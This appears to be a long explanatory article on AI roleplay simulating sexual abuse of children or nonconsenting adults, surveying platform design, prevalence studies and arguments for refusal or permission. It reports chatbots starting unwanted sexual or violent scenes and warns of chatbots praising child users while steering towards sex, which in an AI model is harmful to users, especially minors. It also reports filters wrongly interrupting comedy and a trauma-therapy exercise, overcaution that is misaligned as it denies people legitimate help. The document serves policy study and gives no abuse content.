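# Rules for AI Roleplay That Simulates the Abuse of Children or Nonconsenting Adults

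## What abuse roleplay with AI is and who takes part

Abuse roleplay is an interactive story in which a user and an AI system act out sexual or violent abuse. The user types what one character says and does, and the system answers as another character or as the narrator. People do this on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, on companion apps such as Replika, which simulate a lasting relationship with one user, and on character platforms such as Character.AI, where users create and share characters. Some of the characters are children or seem to be, and others are adults who do not consent within the story. Companies, lawmakers and researchers disagree about which of these scenes a system should refuse.

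Written roleplay is older than chatbots. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, point to the co-authored stories and improvised scenes that people have long posted on LiveJournal, Reddit and Discord. On a character platform, a language model replaces the second writer. It is available at any hour, and usually nobody else sees the result. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) contrasts pornography, which people mostly watch passively, with chatbot scenes, which users help to write. In *Invisible No More*, a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) prefer "simulated" violence to "roleplay" because they think "play" makes the conduct sound harmless.

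### How a roleplay service works

A language model continues text, and it will do so in the voice of a character if someone supplies one. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to supply a character. A developer can train the model further until it holds a persona, which gives a more faithful character but takes a lot of data and computing power. Or someone can write the persona into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Character.AI uses the second method, so its users can make characters quickly.

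A creator there must fill in a name and a greeting, and may add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. The character is public unless the creator chooses otherwise. When another user opens a chat, the app gives the model the creator's text, the conversation so far and the user's newest message, and the model writes the character's next turn. Long conversations can exceed what a model can read at once, so some apps store earlier material and retrieve the relevant parts. The user's messages can turn a character the creator described as mild into a violent one, or the reverse.

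Filters can be applied at several points along this path. A developer can train the model to refuse certain scenes. An operator can screen a character's description when the creator submits it, and can use a guard model (a separate classifier) to check the user's messages and the system's answers. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI checked new characters for forbidden words. They also reported a public character whose description called him a paedophile, and it was still online several months later. Users complained that a filter cut replies off midway, so some of the checking evidently happened while the model was generating the reply.

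Several parties can set rules for such a service:

| Who | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model refuses, and on what terms other companies may use it |
| App operator | Which characters to host, which filters to run, who may open an account |
| Character creator | The character's age, personality and opening scene, and who can find it |
| App store | Whether to list the app, and with what age rating |
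| Payment firm | Whether to process the operator's subscriptions |

Governments can pressure any of them. When Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned companion services about how they protect children, the character-sharing site Chub AI left the country.

How much control each party has depends on how the user reaches the model. With ChatGPT, one company is both developer and operator. Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, is subject to both its developer's policies and the network's. Control is weakest where people trade character cards, small files that hold a persona and work with many models. In an example from McGlynn and colleagues, one person writes a card on Chub AI and posts it on Reddit, and another person loads it into a different program. If that program runs a downloaded model on the user's machine, there may be no operator, app store or payment firm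 involved, and the developer cannot see what its model is writing.

Some abuse roleplay takes place on such private set-ups. The security firm UpGuard (2025) searched for privately run model servers that their owners had left readable from the internet, and monitored two that were producing erotic roleplay. Over 24 hours it counted 108 scenarios, five of them with child characters. Two servers are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that rules for the big platforms don't cover all abuse roleplay.

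### Who is in the scene, and who is typing

Four cases need keeping apart, because the possible harm falls on different people in each.

A minor character is a fictional character whose stated age is under 18. Because a creator can type any age, the category also includes apparent minors, whose described body, behaviour or setting suggests a child, whatever their stated age. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a study by the network-analysis firm Graphika, looked for personas of sexualised minors on and around five character platforms: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. The study found more than 10,000 chatbots with such labels, according to *Harmful AI Character Chatbots*, Graphika's page of press coverage. This figure does not show how many people used the chatbots.

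Other scenes involve only fictional adults. In nonconsent roleplay, one of them does not agree to what happens, as in stories about kidnapping or a violent husband. No child or identifiable person appears in these scenes, so they can harm only the user or, through the user, people the user later deals with.

In real-person roleplay, the character has the identity of a real person, living or dead. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes simulations of public figures among the more than 10 million user-made characters on Character.AI. A creator can just as easily model a character on a former partner or a colleague, who has a stake in the scene but takes no part in it.

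The remaining case is defined by the user's age: the user is a minor. It can overlap with any of the others. A 15-year-old who writes a romance with a 15-year-old character is subject to any rules the platform has for minor characters and any it has for young users, which protect different things.

The risks also depend on the user's role, which may be the abuser, the victim, or a narrator who controls every character. The concern that roleplay rehearses an offence applies most directly to users who play the abuser. For users who play the victim, the more likely concerns are distress and becoming used to mistreatment. A policy based only on a scene's theme will treat both groups alike.

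It also matters whether the user or the system starts the abuse. McGlynn and colleagues use "chatbot-simulated" for abuse scenes that the user begins and the system helps to write, and "chatbot-driven" for abuse that the system begins, such as unsolicited sexual messages. Deng and colleagues found examples of both in interviews with 16 adults in Australia. One man repeatedly opened sexual conversations with a character, while another user's characters became sexual when the user did not want them to. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), also based on interviews, reports that the most pervasive harm people described was sexual, violent or distressing content that they had neither started nor wanted. A rule about what adults may choose to write does not address these users' complaint, which is about a faulty product.

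### Text, images and voice

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as defined here, depicts a real child. Virtual child imagery means sexual images of children that someone drew or made by computer without depicting a real child. If an AI system alters a photograph of a real child to make a sexual image, the result is CSAM. Many organisations also use "CSAM" for wholly AI-generated images.

Most abuse roleplay is text. Unlike a written scene, a realistic image can show a person, pass for the record of a crime, and leave investigators unsure whether a child needs rescue. It can also spread as a file far from the chat that produced it. Many laws on child abuse material cover only visual depictions for this reason, so a text chat and an image from the same app can have quite different legal standing. One service can raise both problems. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, from the Internet Watch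 Foundation, records that the British charity, which works to remove such images, acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images from a single site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. The site also offered roleplay with child characters.

In voice roleplay, a synthetic voice can copy a real person, which turns a fictional scene into real-person roleplay. The voice can also sound like a child even when the written description gives an adult age, and a filter that checks only the transcript will miss this.

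### What people write into characters

The fullest evidence on what users want from such characters comes from Kieserman and colleagues. Between April and August 2025, they collected 5,761,412 character descriptions written by 337,863 creators on Character.AI, a platform with over 20 million active users. They analysed 2,468 descriptions in English, of which 1,468 were the most popular on the site by messages exchanged or by upvotes and 1,000 were chosen at random. They coded relationships and themes themselves and used a language model to extract simple facts such as age and gender, after checking its output against human coding of 149 characters.

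The popular sample shows which characters people use, while the random sample shows which ones people write. The median character had about 29 million interactions in the popular sample and 796 in the random one.

| Share of descriptions with | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
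| Any stated age | 23% | 16% |

All four themes are more common among the characters that people use most. But the categories are broad. "Intimate" covers everyone from a wife to a secret crush. A description counted as violent if it said the character had a murderous temper or worked for the mafia, and the language was seldom graphic. The 22 percent therefore covers much more than abuse roleplay, although it includes partners who hit the user and captors who imprison them.

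In Character.AI scenarios, the character was more often violent towards the user than the reverse, and scenarios that put the user in danger often led to romance. When power was unequal, the character usually had more of it, for instance as the user's boss. People who argue publicly about abuse roleplay tend instead to picture a user who acts out violence on a compliant machine.

The figures on age need care. Among descriptions that stated an age, 21 percent of the popular sample and 28 percent of the random sample included a character between 13 and 17, and 4 percent in each included one under 13. Most descriptions stated no age. Measured against the whole popular sample, about 5 percent had a character of 13 to 17 and about 1 percent a younger child. In their discussion Kieserman and colleagues write that an "overwhelming majority" of characters were coded as underage, which their own counts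 contradict. The counts may still miss apparent minors, since a fifth of the popular descriptions had a school or other educational setting and many of those gave no number. The age figures also cover every kind of character, including those in adventure stories with no intimate content, and Character.AI at that time admitted users from 13, who might well want characters of their own age. (It has since restricted minors' access.)

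These findings describe what creators wrote. Kieserman and colleagues did not see the chats, so they cannot say how often a violent description led to a violent scene. The study also offers little evidence about real-person roleplay, because the site index they started from left out popular characters that impersonate real people. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts, most by users of the platform. Complaints that characters were not sexual enough far outnumbered complaints that they were too sexual, but one user warned others about a chat in which the character became sexually coercive.

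### How common it is

No figure covers only abuse roleplay among adults, and related figures vary with what the researchers counted. *Beyond Her*, by Deng and colleagues, comes closest to observing adults directly. For a week, 102 experienced users chatted with copies of popular Character.AI characters. The researchers ran all 17,305 exchanges through an automated classifier and checked the flagged ones by hand. They found 1,658 violent exchanges, nearly 10 percent, and only 23 sexual ones. The participants knew that researchers were storing their chats, and the characters ran on a mainstream OpenAI model, so the sexual count is probably far below what happens in private. Surprisingly, participants with low scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety had the highest share of violent exchanges, at 13.6 percent, compared with 4 to 6 percent in the three more troubled groups. The groups were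 small, so a few participants with many violent exchanges could account for the gap.

*State of AI* (2026) analysed requests that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects apps to many models. Measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, roleplay made up about 52 percent of the text that open models handled there. Across all models, 15.4 percent of roleplay tokens carried an "adult" tag. Token counts are a poor guide to the number of people, since one long story can contain more tokens than hundreds of short questions, and the tag does not separate abuse from consensual sex. McGlynn and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual roleplay made up over 12 percent of queries, but it describes older models under older rules.

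On Reddit, people write about companionship and romance with their bots more than about sex. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) sorted 5,504 posts from AI companion communities. Of the 970 that were mainly about the user's relationship with their own bot, 8 percent dealt chiefly with sexual content, while companionship and romance took about 46 percent each. People may keep quiet about the scenes they find shameful.

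The evidence on young people is more direct. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, and 67 percent said they had used an AI chatbot or companion. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) examined what 3,363 users under 18 typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. Sixteen percent had engaged in sexual roleplay at least once, and 21 percent had written something violent. Both were more common among younger users. In the age groups under 12, sexual roleplay appeared on 11 to 19 percent of the days a child used an app. The two themes often appeared on the same day in the same app, and the coders noted high rates of roleplay that was both sexual and violent.

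These percentages describe children who already used AI apps and whose parents had installed a paid monitoring service. Maheux and colleagues think the true rates may be higher, because other children have less supervision. The true rates could also be lower if parents buy monitoring for children who already worry them. "Violence" included any punch or slap, whether or not it was part of a story. Some of the youngest "users" were probably parents or siblings on a shared device. The software recorded only what the child typed, so Maheux and colleagues could not tell how often the chatbot had raised these subjects first.

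## The case for refusing all sexual roleplay with minor characters

The simplest proposed rule is that an AI system should refuse all sexual roleplay with a minor character, whatever the user's age or motive. Most of the arguments for it come from child-protection organisations and from scholars who defend bans on virtual child imagery. They usually have images or robots in mind, so each argument needs to be checked to see whether it also applies to text-only roleplay.

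Some arguments for refusal rest on predictions about what users will later do to real children, while others would hold even if no offence followed. To separate the two, Danaher's *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* considers whether a "purely robotic" act, one that neither encourages nor discourages the same act with a human being, would still be wrong.

### Rehearsal with a partner that agrees

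Much grooming consists of typed conversation, so a roleplay in which an adult slowly wins a minor character's trust resembles the offence more closely than a film or a doll does. Kieserman and colleagues warn that adults "can rehearse exploitative dynamics under the guise of fiction", and they saw nothing on Character.AI to stop an adult from writing a child character and sexualising it. The Internet Watch Foundation's report on AI-generated abuse imagery (IWF, 2026) lists simulated sexual conversations with children among the risks of text-only chatbots.

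Rehearsing with a chatbot may teach little, because a character written to give in does not behave like a real child, who may be frightened or bored or about to tell a parent. But rehearsal could still do damage if it makes the first message to a real child easier to send. Kieserman and colleagues did not study offending, so their data cannot show whether it does. The rehearsal argument also leaves out users who play the younger part, some of whom may be survivors. One Reddit user in the data replayed situations that had once triggered mental health episodes, and valued a setting where they could neither get hurt nor hurt anyone, though the user did not say in the post that the situations were sexual.

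Supporters of refusal add that chatbots are unusually accommodating. Kieserman and colleagues contrast a celebrity or a character in a book, whose persona is fairly fixed, with a chatbot that adapts to each message and so creates an illusion of a two-way relationship. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that users find material more emotionally engaging when they can customise it, and they mention chatbots as one way to do this. The IWF is concerned that a chatbot that praises and validates a child user while steering towards sex repeats a groomer's pattern. If an adult user plays the abuser, the same tendency to praise would result in the character being abused expressing approval.

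Writing the child character to object would not help much, because a character who resists turns the scene into one of force. The only objection that helps is for the system to step out of the story and decline to continue, which is what supporters of a refusal rule already want.

### Whether a chat is worse than a story

A novel can describe the same abuse, so anyone who would let the novel stand needs a reason to treat the chat differently.

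The usual reason for treating roleplay differently from fiction is that a roleplayer makes the abuser's choices, while a reader only follows them. Philosophers have debated a similar question about video games since 2009, when Luck posed the "gamer's dilemma" of why most people tolerate murder in a game but recoil from child abuse in one, although neither has a victim. Coghlan and Cox (2023), in *Between death and suffering*, look for the answer in how differently players imagine and feel the two kinds of act. One plausible difference is that a player who shoots a bystander seldom wants to kill anybody, whereas a user in a sexual scene usually wants the arousal it offers. That distinguishes sexual roleplay from a shooting game, but not from erotic fiction, whose readers may also want arousal.

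Adaptation is a better candidate, but human co-writers adapt too. They can also feel disgust, stop, or tell someone. Kieserman and colleagues make a related comparison with the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, where people write stories that others can read and comment on. A chatbot scene has no such audience and no built-in ending.

They also point out that older platforms hosted what users wrote, whereas a chatbot company's own model produces the text. This difference is the strongest one they cite, because it doesn't depend on how the scene affects the user. A publisher may decline a manuscript without claiming that it would cause a crime, and a company whose model won't write the scene leaves the user free to write it alone. But the difference gives companies a much stronger reason to refuse than it gives governments to punish users.

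### Normalisation and the grooming of real children

IWF's 2026 report names two key concerns about chatbots modelled as children: the chatbots may normalise harmful sexual behaviour, and they give offenders an outlet for acting on sexual thoughts about children. IWF counts this outlet as a harm, while people who defend simulated abuse count it as a benefit because they see it as a substitute for real offending.

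Ó Ciardha and colleagues set out how normalisation might work. People who view CSAM seldom say that abuse is good, but they tell themselves that their own viewing hurts nobody, and synthetic material makes that easier to believe. The paper describes two routes into offending. Some people move from legal adult pornography to more extreme material as the familiar kind stops exciting them. Others have a long-standing sexual interest in children but have held back out of conscience or fear of the law, and an apparently safe version weakens those restraints. Online communities that approve of the material can speed this up. A private chat has no such community, although an obliging character might have some of the same effect.

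*The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Christensen and Vickery, 2023) reports similar claims, drawn from an analysis of 25 newspaper articles about offenders caught with virtual material, which the paper takes to include written stories. The director of a support centre for abuse survivors saw a "very real" link between viewing such images and pursuing abuse, even when the images were cartoons. A judicial officer said the material could "degrade and incite". One offender with more than 30,000 images, all cartoon or computer-generated, feared they were leading him towards worse offences, including against children.

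These witnesses should be taken seriously, but they saw only people the police had caught, and in all but seven of the cases the offender also had real CSAM. Christensen, Moritz and Pearson (2021), in *Psychological perspectives of virtual child sexual abuse material*, go further and write that virtual material can act as a "progressive addiction". Their paper is theoretical and reasons from what psychologists believe about users of material with real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues themselves call the evidence of a direct link between harm-minimising beliefs and offending "scant". The normalisation argument depends on evidence about offending, and there is even less of it for text. Gray (2015), in *Virtual victims*, explains that Britain nevertheless bans virtual imagery because of such indirect harm.

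A more concrete danger is that offenders use the output on real children. Christensen and Vickery describe how an abuser can show a child virtual material to make sexual demands seem normal, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that offenders already use fabricated images to desensitise and blackmail children. A transcript is much less useful for either purpose, but it can supply wording for an offender to use with a child. *CAREBench*, a set of child-safety tests described in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), has a category for users who ask an AI system to help them build rapport with a minor or separate one from protective adults. A company could forbid that kind of help and still permit fiction. Supporters of a full ban can fairly answer that a roleplay may produce the same lines without the user stating a purpose.

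### Objections that need no later offence

The IWF says AI-generated abuse imagery is "not a victimless crime", partly because some models were trained on real abuse material, which it says embeds the trauma of real children in whatever those models produce. A user's later good behaviour cannot undo this wrong to survivors. The argument applies to image generators, and extends to written chat only if the language model was trained on comparable records.

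Another complaint is that such scenes insult people who lived through abuse by making entertainment of it. Patridge (2011), in *The Incorrigible Social Meaning Of Video Game Imagery*, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings being hurt. Patridge argues that some images carry a meaning in a given society that a player can't dismiss by saying "it's only a game", and that how we respond to that meaning reflects on our character. Patridge concludes that game designers have a duty to work against it. The argument applies easily to a public page that advertises a sexualised child character, which survivors and everyone else can see, but it is less clear what a private chat expresses, or to whom.

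Danaher gives two reasons why even the purely robotic act would be wrong. It may require or encourage a desire for the real act. Even if it doesn't, it shows a troubling insensitivity to what the act means, and he thinks this can make it a public wrong in a culture that has belittled sexual assault. He presents the argument as tentative and says it becomes more persuasive as the robot becomes more human in looks, movement and intelligence. A text character has a good deal of humanlike intelligence but no humanlike looks or movement, so by his criteria the case against a chat is weaker than the case against a robot.

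A third objection concerns equality. Levy's *Virtual child pornography* (2002) finds the evidence that virtual material harms children inconclusive at best, but argues that child pornography, real or virtual, eroticises inequality, which in a sexist society helps keep women subordinate. This could be true even if no child were harmed, but it is still a claim about effects and is hard to test.

A review of the essay collection *Emerging Ethical Issues of Life in Virtual Worlds* (2010) makes a point that complicates all the arguments from character. The reviewer concedes that sexual roleplay with child avatars tends to form bad character, but adds that it may show some moral restraint if the user is resisting a much worse temptation. What the roleplay reveals about someone's character would then depend on what they would otherwise have done.

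### What refusal costs, and who should bear the doubt

Even a weak argument can justify a rule that excludes almost nothing of value. In *Virtual Vice*, Wilder (2023) argues that the US Supreme Court should reconsider its protection of virtual child imagery, and quotes the court's older view that child pornography has "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis" value. But the court was describing material made with real children. Fiction about abuse includes serious novels and survivors' own writing, and some Character.AI users said on Reddit that the service helped them finish stories they had abandoned.

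A ban's scope determines how much of this is lost. A system can refuse to write the sexual scene and still help with a story in which a character was abused. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing its model on text that sexualises minors and on related but harmless requests, such as a person disclosing abuse or a parent asking how to recognise grooming. If a model can distinguish between them, the loss is small. Another drawback is displacement. Kieserman and colleagues expect that heavy restrictions on sexual content in general would send some users to less regulated sites.

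The precautionary argument is that wrongly allowing this roleplay would harm children, while wrongly refusing it would only deprive some adults of a fantasy. Ó Ciardha and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who calls AI-generated abuse imagery harmless, or even less harmful, and demand "extraordinary evidence". They reject the comparison with controlled drugs, which a clinic can give in measured doses under supervision, because people use synthetic material alone and without limit. They leave room for research into some carefully controlled material, different from what circulates now, that might help certain people avoid offending.

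Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he had previously argued that regulators should not ban a new technology before they have good data on its effects. Child sex robots tested that view because the roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested using them in treatment, much as doctors use methadone for heroin addiction. Danaher finds good reasons to restrict them unless researchers have a reasonable prospect of testing Arkin's idea. He thinks they probably don't, so he recommends the utmost caution.

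The weak point of this argument is its assumption that only permission puts children at risk. If the outlet hypothesis is true for some users, refusal endangers children too, and precaution alone can't settle which policy is better. That takes something more, such as evidence that reinforcement is more likely, or the moral objections above. The "extraordinary" standard is also too demanding for text, since a typed scene about an invented child plausibly does less harm than a picture made from a real child's photograph. Precaution works better as advice to a company than as a ground for prison, because a company that has doubts can decline to supply the scene.

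### The stricter version

Several of these arguments extend beyond minor characters. If a scene is wrong because of what it expresses, or because it makes inequality exciting, nonconsent roleplay between adults may be wrong for the same reason. Danaher's tentative case for criminal law covers robots that imitate an adult's refusal as well as those that imitate children. But he limits it to clear signals, such as an unambiguous verbal no, and excludes robots built for women who fantasise about being the victim, since he sees no issue for the criminal law there. That exception could cover many scenes on Character.AI, where the character threatens the user more often than the reverse.

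An article on sex robots in the New Statesman (2017) also argues from principle. It concedes that no research proves violent pornography causes violence against women, but objects that sex robots create a world in which women's voices, and their right to say no, are absent. The article thus objects to a machine that cannot refuse, while Danaher objects to one that refuses and is overridden. Anyone who accepts both objections has a reason to end sexual roleplay with machines altogether. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots rape and representation*, raises the prior question of whether "rape", or even "simulated rape", correctly describes what someone does to a robot.

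Few organisations have asked companies to refuse all sexual roleplay with minor characters. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that campaigns against pornography, says that adults who use romantic or sexual AI tools report more depression and lower life satisfaction. Yet its statement *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) asks companies only to keep minors away from chatbots until the companies can prove the chatbots are safe. The statement also describes the GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate the same month, as making it a crime to provide chatbots that promote sexual violence. Courts would then have to decide whether a story about a kidnapping does so.

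*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users were unsure which scenes of coercion and abuse were acceptable, and concludes that platforms must enforce limits instead of leaving the decision to users. But it doesn't call for a ban. The association with depression doesn't justify one either, because unhappy people may be the most likely to seek out such tools. The appeal to women's right to say no is weakened by the fact that some women write these scenes for themselves and, unlike victims of real abuse, can end the story whenever they like.

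## The case for allowing fictional abuse between an adult and a machine

Defenders of abuse roleplay between an adult and a machine rely on two arguments. The first, based on liberty, is that the state, and perhaps the company too, has no reason to interfere with a scene that depicts no real person and hurts nobody. The second is the outlet hypothesis, that simulated abuse replaces some real offending. Campaigners often make both arguments, but a person can accept one without the other. A civil libertarian can defend the roleplay without proof that it prevents crime, and a clinician who hopes to test simulated material on patients may accept a ban everywhere else.

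### A scene without a victim

When a user invents a kidnapping and a language model narrates it, nobody acts it out or films it. If both characters are fictional adults, the user is the only person involved. Supporters of allowing such scenes conclude that they are private fantasies in written form, and that outsiders have no more right to police them than to police daydreams.

Free-speech advocates add that legal protection for expression should not depend on the technology used. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American civil liberties group, sought to intervene in a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes the group's work as making sure that courts protect expression consistently, whatever means people use for it. Under that principle, a chatbot story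 deserves the same protection as a novel.

Some writers extend the argument to fictional children. Jeremy Malcolm, in Internet Policy Review's *Drawing the line* (2025), objects to "the policing of imagination" and says it diverts resources from real abuse. He cites British figures from his own organisation, the Center for Online Safety and Liberty. According to these, prosecutions over images of real abuse have fallen by nearly 60 percent since a peak in 2016–17, while prosecutions over fictional content have risen by about a third, to roughly 40 percent of all image offences. The figures are weak evidence of diversion. If they are right, the drop in real-image cases was about nine times as large as the rise in fictional ones, so most of the drop probably has another cause.

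The Prostasia Foundation, a volunteer-run nonprofit that campaigns on child protection and free expression, similarly called the arrest of an author over fictional stories a distraction from serious investigations. But the liberty argument doesn't depend on police budgets, because anyone who thinks nobody should go to prison for a story will think so even if the police have time to spare.

Critics such as Patridge and Danaher object to what a scene expresses, so they won't accept that it is permissible just because it has no real victim. Defenders can reply that readers tolerate brutal novels without assuming that the author approves of the brutality. That reply works better for a story with some purpose beyond arousal, and a company usually can't tell whether a scene has one.

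### What filters stop by mistake

Writers have a more practical complaint. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who had used language models said the filters edited their material before they could explore it. A comedian may draft a joke, decide it is offensive or no good, and rework it. If the model won't produce the draft, the comedian can't make that decision. One participant thought performers should be able to set the filters themselves. The participants were comedians using models that are now old, but a novelist drafting a rape scene works in much the same way.

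A filter can harm someone who is dealing with trauma. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) examines how models handle prolonged exposure, a treatment in which a patient recounts a frightening memory in detail while the therapist keeps the account going. In one example, the client is describing a past hostage-taking and has reached the moment when the sirens start. A therapist following the protocol would ask how the gunman reacts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead responded as if the hostage-taking were still happening, with advice to breathe slowly, follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene and find a secure place if possible.

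A model that wrongly interrupts a therapy exercise could also wrongly interrupt a survivor who replays an assault as a story. The therapy example shows only that a badly judged interruption can do harm, not that replaying an assault without a therapist is helpful.

### What users say they gain

Most of the benefits users report involve comfort and storytelling, not sex. The Reddit user who replayed old triggers on Character.AI said it had been an important part of recovery and had helped them find better strategies for life. Kieserman and colleagues also quote someone who felt healthier after bonding with characters who acted as parents, and another who thought the habit had drawn them away from more harmful addictions.

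None of these posters says that they are rehearsing an assault they survived, although that is the user for whom permission would matter most.

The fullest account of why people seek out dark stories is about teenagers. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso spent eight months observing Character.AI's official community on the chat service Discord. They analysed 4,172 self-introductions, half of them from people who gave their age as 13 to 17, and 148 other posts by users under 18. Of the under-18s who introduced themselves, 59 percent had made at least one character.

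Many of those characters were unpleasant on purpose. Teenagers engaged in "angsty play", the study's term for writing traumatised or manipulative characters and asking for sad stories with no comfort at the end. One 14-year-old created a group of fake friends who exclude the user. Some teenagers were bored and wanted a good cry. Others said such characters helped them vent anger, or that they projected their own problems onto the characters they played.

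Other teenagers acted out kidnappings and mass murder because they found it funny. An older user remembered long torture scenes from childhood and insisted they "meant nothing". Blake and colleagues compare this to children starving their characters in the computer game *The Sims*. They regard much of this behavior as ordinary testing of limits, though they don't claim all of it is harmless.

These users often ran into the filters. They complained that villains suddenly started behaving morally, and that the app blocked fantasy violence and descriptions of scars and wounds. Blake and colleagues want systems to account for why someone is writing a scene as well as its content, since the same brooding character may entertain one teenager and help another work through something painful, but they leave open how a system could distinguish these cases.

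The study is limited because people who join a fan server are unusually keen, and the researchers could not verify ages or read any chats. It also gives no support to sexual roleplay. Young users complained about characters that forced romance into the story, even when the user was playing a child or a relative, and one asked for characters that would seek consent first. In a poll that users organised, 57 percent of about 4,000 voters chose 17, the highest age anyone chose, as the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised.

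The evidence that sexual scenes benefit users is weaker. Fabes reports that many Replika users felt a loss when the company removed erotic roleplay, and that the company reversed the decision. People quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* valued exploring sexual content that they feared others would find unacceptable. They also described being hooked, partly because the chatbot would produce exactly what they wanted. A study of addiction will find people who can't stop, so it can't show how common such people are.

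None of these accounts deals specifically with nonconsent roleplay. For now, the case for allowing it rests on an adult's freedom to choose it, and there is little evidence that it benefits the adult.

### How an outlet is supposed to work

The outlet hypothesis concerns people who might otherwise abuse a child or look at CSAM. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of it, though the paper covers fictional material in general, from written stories to dolls, not chatbots specifically. It starts from the psychologist Michael Seto's motivation-facilitation model, in which an offence requires both a motive, such as attraction to children or a high sex drive, and something that makes acting on it easier, such as antisocial traits, alcohol or access to a child. The hypothesis is that an outlet weakens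 the motive.

For fiction to replace real abuse, the person must accept it as a substitute. Radio Free's *Against Moral Panic or Dolls Aren't Real Kids* (2025), an opinion article, compares this to ice cream customers, some of whom will accept artificial vanilla if it costs half as much as real vanilla. With abuse, the reasons to accept a substitute include the risk of prison and a guilty conscience. On this reasoning, a law that punishes fiction as severely as CSAM removes one reason to switch to fiction.

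If the person does switch to roleplay, demand for CSAM falls. That helps children even if the person would never have touched one, because making and sharing the material harms them. Lievesley and colleagues cite interviews in which some people attracted to children said that masturbating to fantasies helped them avoid it.

Supporters also argue that sexual release through the fiction would reduce the urge to seek out a real child, and that the person would no longer have to suppress the attraction. Lievesley and colleagues cite research in which people who suppressed their attraction felt at greater risk of offending.

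Finally, relief might bring people into contact with help. Some people attracted to children want support with sexual frustration, and they might engage more easily with a service that addressed it.

Lievesley and colleagues acknowledge that the material might instead heighten arousal and encourage beliefs that excuse abuse. Some people attracted to children say they manage the risk by not masturbating at all. Fiction and CSAM might be what economists call complements, so that more use of one means more use of the other.

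People who work on prevention tend to fear this outcome. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity, says in *CEO Deborah Denis appears on BBC News to discuss role of AI* that sexual fantasy about children reinforces the attraction. *Sexual rights, child rights, and the ethics of prevention* (2025) supports Cuvalo and Wekerle, who find no evidence that people who use childlike dolls pose less of a risk than people who don't. Lievesley and colleagues, however, read an early survey of doll owners more hopefully.

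Those hopes warrant some caution because the Prostasia Foundation, which campaigns against prosecuting fiction, paid for the review by Lievesley and colleagues. One author ran the foundation, and another had been on its advisory board.

A bolder version of the argument compares the number of people an outlet would help with the number it would make worse. In a post that Prostasia shared, the writer Aella says that if something increased paedophilic behaviour in 1 percent of paedophiles and reduced it in 99 percent, "we would be terrible people to not do it". Her percentages are hypothetical, and counting people doesn't show whether total abuse would fall. Lievesley and colleagues stress that many people attracted to children never offend. An outlet has no offences to prevent among them, so the harm from a few people who offended more could outweigh the benefit to a great many who merely felt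 better.

Much child sexual abuse would continue even if an outlet for attraction to children worked perfectly. Lievesley and colleagues cite estimates that this attraction is the main or only motive for about 25 to 50 percent of people imprisoned for sexually abusing a child.

### A treatment or a consumer product

The researchers who take the outlet hypothesis most seriously are interested in it as a treatment. *Virtual child pornography as potential remedy against child sexual abuse*, an undergraduate literature review by van Es at Maastricht University, suggests that clinicians might give virtual child imagery to some patients and withhold it from others whom it could push towards offending. She rules out real material because its production requires the abuse of children. Her optimism comes from crime figures in countries that once tolerated child pornography, and she concedes that nobody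 knows whether virtual images would have the same effect. Researchers in the Netherlands can't test this because Dutch law has banned virtual images since 2002.

Lievesley and colleagues propose first testing fictional material within an existing course for people who have committed offences, such as Britain's Healthy Sex Programme. Researchers would measure whether participants who used the material had fewer deviant fantasies and became less preoccupied with sex. They would test it in the community only if the first trial went well. When Lievesley and colleagues wrote, nobody had run such a trial with any kind of fictional material.

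A companion app has none of these controls. Anyone who signs up can use it for as long as they like, and if it charges a subscription, the operator has a financial reason to keep them using it. A therapist would treat compulsive use as a warning sign, but the operator may see it as customer loyalty. The app also won't direct users to help unless someone builds that in, and a person who finds the chat satisfying may put off looking for help.

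Good results from a clinic would therefore not show that an open product is safe.

### Where each argument stops

The liberty argument is most persuasive when every character is a fictional adult, and some permissions cover only that case. In Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*, a speaker recalls a report in The Atlantic about Grok's standing instructions. After an update in autumn 2025, the instructions included a statement that there were no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes.

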